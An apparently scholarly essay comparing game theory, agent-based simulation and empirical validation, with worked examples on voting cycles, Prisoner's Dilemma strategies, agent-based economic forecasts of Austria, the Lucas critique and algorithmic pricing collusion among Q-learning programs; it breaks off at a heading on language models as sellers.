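Chess has an equilibrium because it is a finite game in which both players can see the whole board, but nobody knows what that equilibrium is. A modeller who assumed that chess players were perfectly rational could not predict their first move. Assuming full rationality is therefore only useful in games that the modeller can solve.

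In *Computational and Mathematical Modeling in the Social Sciences*, the political scientist de Marchi complains that people have confused game theory with the definition of rationality, as if giving up one meant giving up the other. He regards game theory as a mathematical tool that suits some problems better than others. He is also suspicious of models whose authors chose limiting assumptions to get a narrow result.

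De Marchi's main example is the standing ovation, which John Miller and Scott Page used for years in a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. Each member of an audience forms an opinion of the performance and decides whether to stand. A game theorist would specify what people gain by rewarding a good performance and what they lose by being the only one standing or the only one seated. A simulator could add the shape of the hall. People respond mainly to those they can see, so those in the middle rows near the stage have more influence than the rest. De Marchi doubts that such a model would yield deductive results, and expects the researcher to fall back on statistics to make sense of its many parameters.

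Even a crude game helps a modeller interpret a simulation of a standing ovation. If everyone mainly wants to do what most others are doing, then everybody standing and everybody sitting are both equilibria. A modeller who knows this will not assume that a run with a good performance and no ovation contains a bug. The simulation is still needed to estimate how often such runs occur in a hall of a given shape, which the game can't predict. De Marchi wants to combine the two methods for reasons like these, and to test the result on data that the researcher did not use to build the model.

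In other cases there is no equilibrium at all. Johnson discusses a well-known example from voting theory. Each voter has a favourite point on a plane of possible policies and votes for whichever of two proposals is closer to it. Suppose there are three voters and their favourite points form a triangle. The three lines that each pass through two of these points have no point in common, so any policy lies off at least one of them. Moving the policy straight towards that line brings it closer to the favourite points of two voters, whose votes are enough to pass the change. The new policy can be defeated in the same way, and so on without end.

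Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is no equilibrium, a suitable series of votes can lead from any policy to any other, including policies that every voter likes less. Other theorists mostly treated this as a problem to solve, adding legislative rules or far-sighted voters to the model until it produced a stable policy. Johnson is wary of this habit because it tempts people to conclude that a real institution exists to provide the stability the model lacked.

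Johnson simulated the bare model on a 100 by 100 plane, with an agenda setter who proposed random steps of up to 5 units. In one run of 500 periods with three voters, a majority approved a change more than 44 per cent of the time, and policies rarely lasted more than five periods. When the three voters' favourite points lay almost in a line, the policy moved to the middle voter's position and then rarely changed. With 11 voters, the policy moved to the centre and wandered somewhat, and it appeared to wander less as he added voters, up to 11,111. He notes that none of this logically contradicts the theorems, but it gives the impression that majority rule is fairly stable.

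Geometry explains the case where the voters are almost in a line. Suppose the voters' favourite points are (0, 0), (100, 0) and (50, 2), and the policy starts at the third. The third voter will oppose any change, so a proposal can pass only if it is closer to both of the other voters than the current policy is. The proposals that qualify form a sliver 4 units long and less than a tenth of a unit wide. A step of random length up to 5 units, in a random direction, lands in it about once in 200 tries.

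An observer who didn't know the theorems might well have reported an equilibrium from this run, although the theorems alone would have led them to expect chaos. The possibility that equilibria don't exist is therefore a good reason to simulate, but it took game theory to establish that there was no equilibrium here.

Simulators also have to make arbitrary choices. Johnson needed a rule for generating proposals, found little guidance on what it should be, considered several and picked a very simple one. He complains that people who simulate agents of limited rationality don't usually test how far their results depend on such details. He makes much the same complaint about rational-choice theorists, who may reduce a player's options to "high" and "low" to make a game solvable, though the solution may not hold when the player can choose anything in between. He says most assumptions of this kind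 are not rigorously investigated. Binmore's demand for robustness tests therefore fairly applies to theorists too.

### When theory allows almost everything

Simulators can also appeal to the folk theorem. If nearly any outcome of a repeated game can be an equilibrium, then knowing the equilibria isn't enough to predict which outcome will occur, and researchers have to study how the agents behave over time.

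In *Bad Arguments in the Comparison of Game Theory and Simulation*, Balzer, Brendel and Hofmann (2001) discuss Axelrod's tournaments and note that simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma turned up new stable combinations of strategies. A game theorist might object that the folk theorems already guaranteed their stability. Balzer and colleagues answer that the theorems cover a huge set of possibilities, so someone can know the theorems without knowing these particular combinations. Similarly, they argue, nobody in quantum physics would claim to know the energy operator just from knowing the standard theorems about operators.

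Binmore accepts most of this. He thinks equilibrium selection is the central problem, and he studied dynamics himself in half a million runs of the Ultimatum Game. But he already knew the game's equilibria when he ran it. Even if the folk theorem makes it necessary to study dynamics, that is no reason to stop working out equilibria.

The theory also rules out some behavior, despite the slogan "anything goes". With the payoffs used above, it rules out full cooperation if the probability δ of another round is below 1/2. If a researcher ran many matches at δ = 0.6 and many at δ = 0.4, and the agents cooperated in every round at both values, they would not be playing an equilibrium at 0.4. The researcher couldn't infer this from one finite log of play, for the reason Rasmusen gave, but could infer it by comparing many matches.

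Balzer and colleagues overstate what the folk theorems can do when they write that applying them yields predictions about stable outcomes from the starting mix of strategies in a population. The theorems describe only the set of equilibria. Predicting an outcome from a starting mix also requires a rule for how the mix changes, such as replicator dynamics, and different rules can lead the same population to different equilibria.

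### A dispute with bad arguments on both sides

Balzer and colleagues mainly try to clear up the debate, and they identify one exaggerated claim on each side. Some simulators hold that a game-theoretic account of complicated social systems is impossible, and some game theorists hold that simulation studies are unsound. They quote John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, as seeing "little hope of a coherent theory" of complex adaptive systems without computer experiments, but add that he also stressed the need for theory. They also quote Binmore's demand for robustness tests designed with knowledge of theory.

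Balzer and colleagues answer the charge of unsoundness by arguing that the parts of a simulation study correspond to the formal parts of a scientific theory, so one can compare the two approaches on the same level. They then look for an advantage in fit with evidence, theoretical fruitfulness, social relevance and simplicity, and conclude that neither exaggerated claim is justified.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks simulation isn't science, but a weaker one to Binmore, who asked for tests of particular simulations. A study can have all the formal parts of a theory while its results still depend on which programs people happened to submit.

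They suggest that simulation is simpler for exploring possibilities and finding new ones, while game theory is simpler for fitting many possibilities into one picture. They also think a social scientist who knows neither would find it easier to learn enough programming to write a simulation than enough game theory to build the equivalent model. Johnson suspects that this ease depends largely on a person's training. Either way, how easy a model is to produce doesn't affect whether its results are evidence. If anything, models that are easy to produce need more checking.

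In *Game theory*, a harsher article in the same issue of the journal, Moss (2001) surveyed game-theoretic models and found none that represented interaction among more than three agents. He describes the literature as remote from anything we observe and offers agent-based simulation as the alternative. Textbook models of auctions and public goods allow any number of players, so his survey is better evidence of what theorists were publishing than of what they could do. But the players in those models are usually alike. Marks, who calls game theory the best framework for analysing strategic interaction, says that in all but the simplest markets, differences between agents make the interactions too complex to solve with formulas.

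### A strategy that fixes its opponent's score

Hilbe and Traulsen argue in *Only the combination of mathematics and agent-based simulations* that evolutionary modelling needs both methods. They begin with the computer scientist William Press, who wanted to find all the stable strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2012 Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described a class of strategies that let a player control the opponent's average score.

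One of them is easy to check. The player looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column.

| Previous round (player, opponent) | Probability of cooperating next | Change from the previous round | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 2/3 | −1/3 | 3 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Defected, cooperated | 2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |
| Defected, defected | 1/3 | +1/3 | 1 |

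The third column treats having cooperated as a probability of 1 and having defected as 0. In every row, the change equals 2 minus the opponent's score, all divided by 3. A probability's net change can't exceed 1 in either direction, however long the match. The opponent's expected average over *n* rounds must therefore be within 3/*n* of 2 points. After 300 rounds, it is between 1.99 and 2.01, whatever the opponent does.

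No number of tournament runs could establish that every opponent averages 2 against this strategy, because there is always another opponent to try. But the proof doesn't show that controlling an opponent's score helps a strategy succeed in a population. Two copies of the strategy average only 2 with each other. The strategy also averages 2 against Tit for Tat, because Tit for Tat's score always stays close to its opponent's. Two copies of Tit for Tat, however, average 3 with each other. In long matches, a small group of Tit for Tat players will therefore spread through a population that uses the controlling strategy.

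With two strategies, a modeller can work out what spreads in a few lines of arithmetic. With hundreds of strategies, a small population, mutations and occasional mistakes, simulation is usually the practical way to find out. The proof for two strategies is still useful, because it gives the modeller a result that a correct program has to reproduce.

### Which version of the demand survives

These arguments refute the strictest of the three things people may mean by game-theoretic foundations, which is that agents must optimise. Chess players can't optimise, and the agents on the grid don't. In both cases, a model of what they actually do is more useful than an assumption that they optimise.

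Researchers should still work out the equilibria and compare them with the simulation runs wherever the calculation is feasible, even if it shows that there is no equilibrium, as with Johnson's voters. But this can't be required of every simulation, because in many models nobody could do the calculation.

The weakest version of the requirement is that the modeller write down the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them. It holds for any simulation whose author makes a claim about incentives. On the grid, for example, the modeller needs the payoffs to predict that the cooperators stop advancing when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 7. The increase gives the defectors on the border 10 points instead of 8.

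## Whether fit to data can stand in for theory

Some critics of simulation care mainly about whether anyone has compared the model with the world, and little about whether the modeller knows game theory. In *What's wrong with social simulations?*, the philosopher Eckhart Arnold (2014) says any scientific study should be able to answer the question "How do we know it's true?", and he thinks many social simulations can't.

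### The missing validation

Arnold relies on a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles that presented agent-based models between 1998 and 2008. The survey distinguishes conceptual validation, which checks that the model's mechanisms resemble those in the real system, from operational validation, which checks the model's output against real data. In 65 per cent of the articles, the authors had not completed both. Only 44 articles included information on where to find the model.

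The 65 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, because none of the surveyed models was meant to predict a real system. Researchers used them to suggest hypotheses or to explore how a system might behave. Arnold accepts that a simulation can serve as a thought experiment, which needs no data of its own, but he thinks this defence applies to few of the surveyed models. A good thought experiment bears on a question that people were already arguing about, and he doubts that yet another variant of a cooperation model does.

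Schelling's segregation model passes Arnold's test because researchers can survey people about how many neighbours of another colour they would accept, and the model's result barely changes if the survey is somewhat inaccurate. Arnold still believes the model is false, because research on American neighbourhoods suggests that people react more to how they expect an area to change than to its present mix. His test only requires that a model be open to this kind of refutation.

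The quantities to measure in Axelrod's model are the payoffs, but nobody knows how much a soldier in the trenches valued a quiet day. Arnold adds that the results depend on the exact payoffs, and that the model can't explain why truces arose on only some stretches of the front.

When a predator approaches a shoal of sticklebacks, one or two fish sometimes swim out to inspect it. In 1987 Manfred Milinski proposed that two inspecting fish play Tit for Tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each turning back if the other hangs back. Biologists argued about the experiments for a decade and then abandoned the hypothesis. By 1997 Milinski and Parker were treating it as an open question whether the fish were cooperating at all.

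This objection applies almost as strongly to purely theoretical models. Arnold says that many game-theoretic explanations are just as hard to connect with anything observable. If nobody can measure a stickleback's payoffs, a proof about the equilibria of the stickleback game is as untested as a tournament. Binmore's robustness tests would not help, because they show what follows from the payoffs, not whether the fish have those payoffs.

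One practical advantage of a formula is that it can yield predictions even when the payoffs are unknown. If T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection, the threshold for grim trigger is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which rises with T. A biologist who knows none of these values can still predict that cooperation is harder to sustain where the temptation to defect is greater, and can test that prediction. Simulation runs with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't supply it, though a modeller could find it by varying the payoffs.

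### Agents built from observation

Moss and Edmonds (2005), in *Towards Good Social Science*, make a similar complaint about mainstream economics and sociology. They randomly chose a theoretical article on patent races from a then-recent issue of *The Economic Journal*. Its only evidence was a reference to a statistical study, which apparently did not draw on studies of actual innovating firms either. Moss and Edmonds call this good scientists doing bad science. They consider the article typical, but one article is a very small sample.

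In their remedy, the modeller first finds out how people describe their own decisions, then writes the agents' rules in the same terms and checks that the agents behave recognisably. If a mathematical formalism can't express what people describe, the modeller should drop it. They argue that no untested theory should constrain the design, and they consider rational choice worse than untested because experiments have contradicted it. In water management, one application they mention, people with conflicting goals can each see whether a model built on their own beliefs produces the results they expect.

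Moss and Edmonds concede that people don't always understand why they act as they do, and that a modeller can rarely talk to everyone involved. Within those limits, asking the people involved is a sound way to do conceptual validation, and it doesn't require an equilibrium. It is also compatible with game theory, since a shopkeeper who says she cut her prices because customers would otherwise have gone next door has described an incentive and one player's side of a game.

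### Political parties with rules of thumb

Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, built a model of this general type. Voters keep reviewing which party to support, and parties keep adjusting their policies. Each party follows one of four rules. An Aggregator moves to the average position of its current supporters. A Hunter repeats its last move if the move gained support, and otherwise moves at random. A Predator heads for the position of the largest party, and a Sticker never moves. Laver first studied how parties with these rules behave, and then ran experiments on the Irish party system as described by a published series of opinion polls.

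A modeller can do all this without solving for an equilibrium, but there are many ways to fit such a model. With five parties and four rules, there are 1,024 ways to assign rules to parties before the modeller decides anything about the voters. Some of these assignments may well track a single series of polls by luck.

Even a perfect fit to data may not show which mechanism produced them. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100 and support the nearer of two parties. Both parties are Aggregators, which move to the average position of their supporters, and they start at 20 and 40. The voters divide at 30, so the parties move to 15 and 65. The voters then divide at 40, so the parties move to 20 and 70. This continues until the parties settle at 25 and 75 with half the vote each.

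Suppose a Sticker at 50 and a Hunter that starts at 20 replace the two Aggregators. The Hunter gains support with every step towards 50, so it ends up beside the Sticker, at about 49. Each again has about half the vote. From then on, the polls will look the same as they did with the Aggregators, but the two models give different predictions for a new party that appears at 51. It would start with 25 per cent of the vote against the Aggregators and 49.5 per cent against the Sticker and the Hunter.

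Data on the parties' positions would distinguish the two models at once, so there is good reason to test agents' behaviour as well as totals. Such tests would still miss some errors. Geyer and Mellacher (2024) point out that almost all models of this family keep the distribution of voters' opinions fixed, though most scholars who use them agree that it changes. A modeller who does this may wrongly credit the parties' strategies with shifts in the polls that happened because voters changed their minds.

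Large price changes in financial markets come in bursts, and Moss found the same pattern in supermarket sales. Moss and Edmonds discuss a range of agent-based models that reproduce these bursts. In these models, agents resist changing their behaviour until something significant happens, and they influence each other but seldom imitate. The match with the data may be a real clue about the agents, but it can't be used to choose between the models, and Moss and Edmonds say that someone still has to check whether real people behave like the agents.

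### Forecasts of a national economy

Forecasting is a harder test, because the modeller can't adjust the model to the data it will be tested on. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of Austria with millions of agents, including 4.7 million economically active people and the firms of 62 industries. The agents follow rules of thumb and use simple statistics to predict growth and inflation from recent values. Most of the parameters come directly from national accounts, tax statistics and similar sources.

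Poledna and colleagues started the model from the state of the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019. They ran it 500 times from each quarter, simulating up to three years ahead, and compared the average with what happened. They did the same with a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type central banks commonly use, in which households and firms optimise with rational expectations. The benchmark was an AR(1) model, which predicts a variable's next change from its last one and contains no agents. The table shows the percentage by which each model reduced the benchmark's forecast error. A minus sign means the error was larger.

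| | GDP, one quarter ahead | GDP, three years ahead | Household consumption, one quarter ahead | Household consumption, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-based model** | 1.7 | −2.7 | −16.1 | 19.7 |
| **DSGE model** | 1.1 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 49.0 |

None of these differences, including the 49 per cent one, is statistically significant. Only 28 of the starting quarters allow a full three-year forecast, and those forecasts overlap heavily, since ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods. Poledna and colleagues used revised statistics that forecasters would not have had at the time, so the exercise was easier than real forecasting.

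"Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model" reasonably concludes that an agent-based model can now compete with standard ones. Its model of the Austrian economy, in which agents don't optimise and equilibrium isn't assumed, forecast about as well as an equilibrium model, so a respectable forecast doesn't require assuming equilibrium. But an AR(1) model, which contains no agents, also did about as well. The accuracy of the agent-based forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the simulated agents resemble real people in Austria.

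Supplying information about the rest of the economy improved the forecasts more than changing the type of model. When Poledna and colleagues gave the simple formula the actual path of exports, imports and government spending, its error in forecasting GDP three years ahead halved.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, tested the Austrian design more broadly. They added a housing market, more varied households and new rules for firms, and made forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting quarters each. Their model had lower errors than Poledna's in 33 of the 38 countries, and they also report a clear advantage over the AR(1) formula. They then estimated how probable the data were under each model relative to the other, and about 65 per cent of these comparisons favoured the new one. The 38 countries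 are not independent tests, however, because they were exposed to much the same world economy in those years.

In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their model beat the benchmarks in forecasting the euro area's Great Recession, sovereign debt crisis and COVID-19 recession. But they designed the model after all three had happened, so the next crisis will be a fairer test.

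### Why economists hesitate

Economists doubted agent-based models long before these forecasts, and Roberto Leombruni and Matteo Richiardi asked why in the title of a 2005 article. Richiardi (2012), in *Agent-based computational economics*, traces the models' weaknesses to the difficulty of interpreting a simulation's results and estimating its parameters. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue that economists do little true simulation because many of them think understanding a result means deriving it from a few basic assumptions, and in a simulation nobody can follow the steps from the assumptions to the outcome.

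Another objection is called the "wilderness of bounded rationality". There is roughly one way to optimise but endless ways to fall short, so a modeller who gives up optimisation can keep choosing rules and parameters until the output matches any pattern.

Richiardi replies that agent-based models are mathematical models in which the state of the system in one period determines its state in the next. He says they can lead to general results, researchers can estimate them from data, and models solved by hand share many of their validation problems. This doesn't fully answer Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's point, because someone can accept that a simulation is mathematics and still not see why it gives its answer.

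The answer on estimation has become much stronger since he wrote. Wiese and colleagues ran their model with many parameter values and trained neural networks to infer which values could plausibly have produced the real data. Poledna and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness differently. They take parameters from public statistics, which leaves little to adjust, and judge the model by its forecasts.

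Estimation sometimes removes the behaviour that a modeller hoped to study. Wiese and colleagues allowed each firm to raise its price when its own costs or the demand for its product rose. In all 38 countries, the estimated strength of both responses was zero, so firms in the fitted model raise prices only in line with expected general inflation. That rule may be fine for forecasting inflation, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of a tax on one industry's fuel, because that industry's prices would not rise relative to anyone else's.

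### When the policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind, now known as the Lucas critique. A stable pattern in past behaviour depends partly on the policy in force at the time, because policy affects what is worth doing. If the government changes the policy, people may behave differently and the pattern may disappear. A model that fitted past data well can therefore fail when someone uses it to choose a new policy.

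In a simple example, many factories share a river, and each can treat its waste or dump it for free. The daily cost of treatment is spread evenly across the factories from 0 to 20 dollars. An inspector visits on 10 per cent of days, during working hours, and fines any factory caught dumping. With a fine of 40 dollars, dumping costs an expected 4 dollars a day, so the 20 per cent of factories that can treat their waste for less will do so, and the other 80 per cent will dump. With a fine of 80 dollars, 60 per cent will dump.

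A modeller who has records from both periods gives each simulated factory a probability of dumping that falls by half a percentage point for every extra dollar of fine. The model fits the records perfectly, and it correctly forecasts 70 per cent dumping in a year when the fine is 60 dollars. When the regulator asks what a fine of 160 dollars would do, the model predicts that dumping would fall to 20 per cent.

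For a few weeks, dumping falls as predicted. Then some managers realise that they can dump at night, when nobody inspects, for 9 dollars in overtime. Nobody did so before because the expected fine was never more than 8 dollars, but now it is 16. The factories that were still dumping switch to nights, and those whose treatment costs more than 9 dollars stop treating and join them. Dumping settles at 55 per cent, so doubling the fine from 80 dollars has reduced it by 5 percentage points instead of the predicted 40. The inspectors now catch nobody, so they may well report that dumping has stopped.

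A model that includes the factories' costs and options gets this right. It also shows that raising the daytime fine above 90 dollars would achieve nothing more, and that inspecting as often at night as by day would reduce dumping to the 20 per cent the regulator wanted. To support a claim about an intervention, the modeller therefore has to represent what the agents want and what else they could do.

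Observation alone would probably have missed the night shift. Interviews before the change would have recorded managers who treated their waste or dumped it by day, and agents built from those interviews would have done the same. A theorist who wrote down a game with only those two actions would also have missed the night shift and predicted 20 per cent. To find it, researchers have to ask the managers what they would do about a much larger fine, or give simulated factories enough freedom to arrive at it on their own.

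Some interventions are harder to get around than others. A restaurant that the government has closed has fewer ways around the rule than a factory facing a fine. Poledna and colleagues used their model to forecast how Austria would recover from its COVID-19 lockdowns, which included such closures. Their results were close to those of Austria's main forecasting institutions. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

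Lucas and the economists who followed him modelled incentives, but they also assumed rational expectations, meaning that people make no systematic errors in predicting the economy, and usually solved for an equilibrium. The river example needs neither. Each manager only has to notice, sooner or later, that 9 is less than 16. How soon they notice matters a good deal to the regulator, and an equilibrium calculation leaves that out.

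The equilibrium can also mislead if the inspectors adapt. Suppose that each month they work the hours when last month's water samples showed dumping, while the factories that dump avoid the hours the inspectors worked last month. In the first month, the factories dump and the inspectors work during the day. The factories move to nights in the second month, and the inspectors follow in the third. The factories return to days in the fourth, the inspectors follow in the fifth, and the cycle repeats. Both sides are responding to incentives, and the inspectors find dumpers every other month. A modeller who assumed equilibrium would have predicted a steady, unpredictable mixture of day and night dumping, and would have had no reason to tell the inspectors that they could break the cycle by moving a month earlier.

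## Pricing algorithms in a market whose equilibrium is known

Many companies let software set their prices, and competition authorities worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Economists have studied this with theory, simulation and field data, so it is a good case for comparing the three methods. Their standard model of the market, unlike a model of a national economy, is small enough to solve.

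### The pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing programs in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products. Both firms set their prices at the same time in every period, and each can see both prices from the period before. A unit costs 1 to make. With 1,000 potential customers, firm 1 sells

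1,000 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1) units, where x = e^(4(2 − p)) for each firm's price p.

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm.

If the firms met only once, both would charge 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium, and each would earn 223. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925 for each product and earn 337.5 on each. At prices between these two, the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both charge 1.78, each earns 323. If one of them then cuts its price to 1.62, it earns 355 in that period, while its rival's profit falls to 236.

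In the repeated game, a profit one period later is worth δ = 0.95 times as much as a profit now, and δ works like the probability of another round in the earlier examples. If both firms play grim trigger, with 1.473 as the punishment price, the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is (355 − 323)/(355 − 223), or about 0.24. Since δ is above this threshold, charging 1.78 can be an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, many other outcomes can be equilibria too, including 1.473 in every period.

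To measure how far the programs get from competition, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − equilibrium profit)/(joint maximum − equilibrium profit).

The profit measure is 0 at the one-period equilibrium and 1 at the joint maximum. When both firms charge 1.78, it is (323 − 223)/(337.5 − 223), or about 0.87. But that price is only 68 per cent of the way from the equilibrium price of 1.473 to the joint-maximum price of 1.925, so the same behaviour produces a lower figure in studies that measure prices than in studies that measure profits.

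### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the last period, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing the best-looking price in every later period. After each period the program updates the one entry it has just used:

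new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose the entry for undercutting is 6,400. The program undercuts, earns 355, and reaches a situation whose best entry is 6,200. The new value is 0.85 × 6,400 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200), or about 6,377. The entry falls even though undercutting was profitable that period, because it led to a situation with worse prospects.

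The program sometimes picks a price at random, so that it also learns about prices that look bad. In the main experiment it did so 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2 per cent after a million. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate except through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was 85 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, it ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

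### Why high prices are not enough

There are at least two possible explanations for these prices. Each program may have learned that undercutting starts a price war and loses more money than it gains. Or undercutting may be profitable, and the programs have failed to learn this. The difference matters to a regulator because, in the second case, a competitor with better software would undercut and prices would probably fall. Calvano and colleagues use the word collusion only for the first case. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs that had no memory and were designed to maximize only current profit still kept prices above equilibrium. Programs like these can't punish a rival for undercutting, so they had probably just learned badly.

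Calvano and colleagues tested the conditions under which, in theory, punishment can't work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and rounding the equilibrium price up to the nearest permitted price could account for about 12 of those points. Programs without memory also priced nearly competitively. But the profit gain rose slightly when δ fell further, which theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also disrupts learning.

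Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

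Researchers need game theory to interpret this test. Without it, they could see that the other firm lowered its price, but not whether the drop was a punishment. In game theory, a punishment must make undercutting unprofitable, which researchers can check by adding up the undercutting firm's profits.

### Slow learning and missing experience

Convergence took hundreds of thousands of periods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that if prices change about once an hour, a million periods would take more than a century. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start rising long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. The 2026 paper also reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in the same market, with each program playing a best response to the other, though only in a subset of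 runs.

A more serious objection is that the programs may not have explored enough. A Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it charged. If undercutting got a poor score while the rival was still choosing at random, the program may rarely try it again. Abada and Lambin made this criticism in 2023, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which also proves that high prices can become locked in once experimentation ends. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning rule so that short-sighted programs also updated the entries for prices they had not charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

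*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can stay high without any threat of punishment, even when the algorithms are reasonable rather than poor learners.

### An audit of the punishment

In 2023 Calvano and colleagues defended their view that the collusion was genuine, partly by citing the results of the forced price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning, repeated the forced cut and got the same result. The rival nearly always cut its price, both programs nearly always returned to their old behaviour, and the forced cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

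They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the joint maximum. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as if it were punishing an undercutter. Epivent and Lambin had already found this. The result doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, which may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, but it would be odd for a cartel to punish a member for charging more.

The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 pairs, the two programs settled on the same prices from all 225 starting situations, so they would have returned to them after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92 per cent of sessions, and took it to mean that the programs reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that tables filled with random numbers also returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time, though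 more slowly than the trained programs.

Their most damaging result comes from holding one program's behaviour fixed and calculating the most profitable plan the other could follow over any number of periods. On average this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program's actual behaviour. For a firm starting with both prices at 1.78, that would mean about 380 a period, more than the 355 it could earn by undercutting a rival that stayed at 1.78. The plan would therefore sometimes have to lead the rival to even higher prices and undercut it there. Both programs were playing exact best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

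Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had found that in about half of their sessions both programs played best responses at the prices they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation tested for gains from changing one price and then returning to the learned behaviour. This fits Calvano and colleagues' description of solving a set of linear equations, since finding the best plan over many periods is not a linear problem. Less thorough training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

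I think the audit refutes the claim that punishment makes undercutting unprofitable in general. It does not refute the narrower claim that a program loses money if it undercuts once and then goes back to pricing as it did before.

### Programs that need a familiar partner

Both teams also tested programs against rivals they had not trained with. Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then climbed most of the way back in less than a tenth of the original training time. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test, with learning switched off, prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way to the joint maximum. Every program in these tests used the same algorithm, so a shared algorithm was clearly not enough for collusion without a shared history.

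This dependence may come from the programs' design. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which each program had a memory of only its own last price, and collusion then carried over to new partners. A program with less memory learns fewer behaviors that work with only one opponent.

The number of permitted prices also matters, but the two teams found effects of different sizes. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices rose only 24 per cent of the way to the joint maximum, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 per cent. They trained every pair for two million periods, whatever the size of the table, so their programs may have needed more time.

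### German petrol stations

Petrol stations provide some of the best field data, because Germany requires them to publish their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, explain how they inferred this from sudden changes in a station's behaviour:

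- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of its response to competitors
- its response to changes in the crude oil price
- its response to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. A station with rising profits might be more willing to pay for it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that brand headquarters help with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

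Higher margins could mean that the software is good at judging what customers will pay. If so, a station with no local competitor should benefit as well, but the researchers found a much stronger effect where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all of them adopted the software, compared with markets where none did. Harrington (2024) quotes the study's finding that margins in these small markets rose *only* if every station adopted. The comparison with local monopolies partly serves the same purpose as the equilibrium price in the simulations, where researchers can calculate what prices would be under competition.

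Stations that adopted pricing algorithms also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The matching could be punishment, but a station simply competing for customers also has good reason to match a cheaper neighbour. Researchers cannot make a real station cut its price 1,000 times to test whether it would have been better off doing so.

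The study has other weak points. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to software, the effects of the new policy could be mistaken for those of an algorithm. The researchers don't know whether competing stations used the same program, though Harrington says that many German stations bought theirs from one supplier, a2i Systems. The estimates have also changed since an earlier working paper by Assad, which put the increase in margins at 9 per cent in markets with competition and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted an algorithm. The direction of the effect has not changed, which is some reassurance, and it matches the price rises in the simulations. But this doesn't show that the stations' software learned in the way Q-learning programs do.

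### Language models as sellers

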